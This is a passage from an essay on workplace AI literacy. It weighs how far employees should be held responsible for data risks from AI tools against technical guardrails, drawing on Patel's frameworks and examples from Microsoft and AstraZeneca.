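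Patel has a good answer to this, because most of his ten pillars are work for the company, not for individual employees. The IAPP's Isabelle Roccia also sees literacy as a way to build a culture of responsible AI across an organisation, which goes beyond giving individuals duties. But employers could still use training as an excuse. It would be fairer to hold employees responsible only for what they could see and control. For example, an employee who pastes a customer list into a public chatbot after a clear warning is partly to blame, but one whose company assistant shows them a colleague's salary because of a permissions error is not.

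That salary example raises the objection that technical controls may prevent more harm than knowledge does. PROTECT, Patel's own list of seven data risks, gives this objection some support. Two of the risks, the use of unapproved public tools and internal projects that bypass review, depend largely on what employees choose to do. The other five are vendors that exploit unclear terms, technical attacks, assistants that expose sensitive files, unlawful transfers of data abroad, and breaches of copyright, contract or regulation. Employees can contribute to some of these, but engineers, lawyers and procurement staff can usually do more to prevent them. Microsoft's *Empowering employees and protecting your organization through agent governance* goes further and proposes that agent-building tools include enough guardrails to make the agents "essentially self-governing".

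Patel's employer, AstraZeneca, also relies on such controls. *How AstraZeneca governs agentic AI at enterprise scale*, an account by the software vendor Domino Data Lab, describes compliance rules built into code and platforms and recommends logging every action an agent takes. Patel includes guardrails in both of his frameworks, so he can accept much of the objection.

Patel can still argue that guardrails inside approved platforms don't cover the chatbot on an employee's own phone and can't reliably detect when a plausible answer is false. Blocking an agent's access to a payroll file is more dependable than training employees to keep the file away from it, because the block still works when they are tired or in a hurry. But if the agent is allowed to read the file and gets the total wrong, someone has to know enough to check it.
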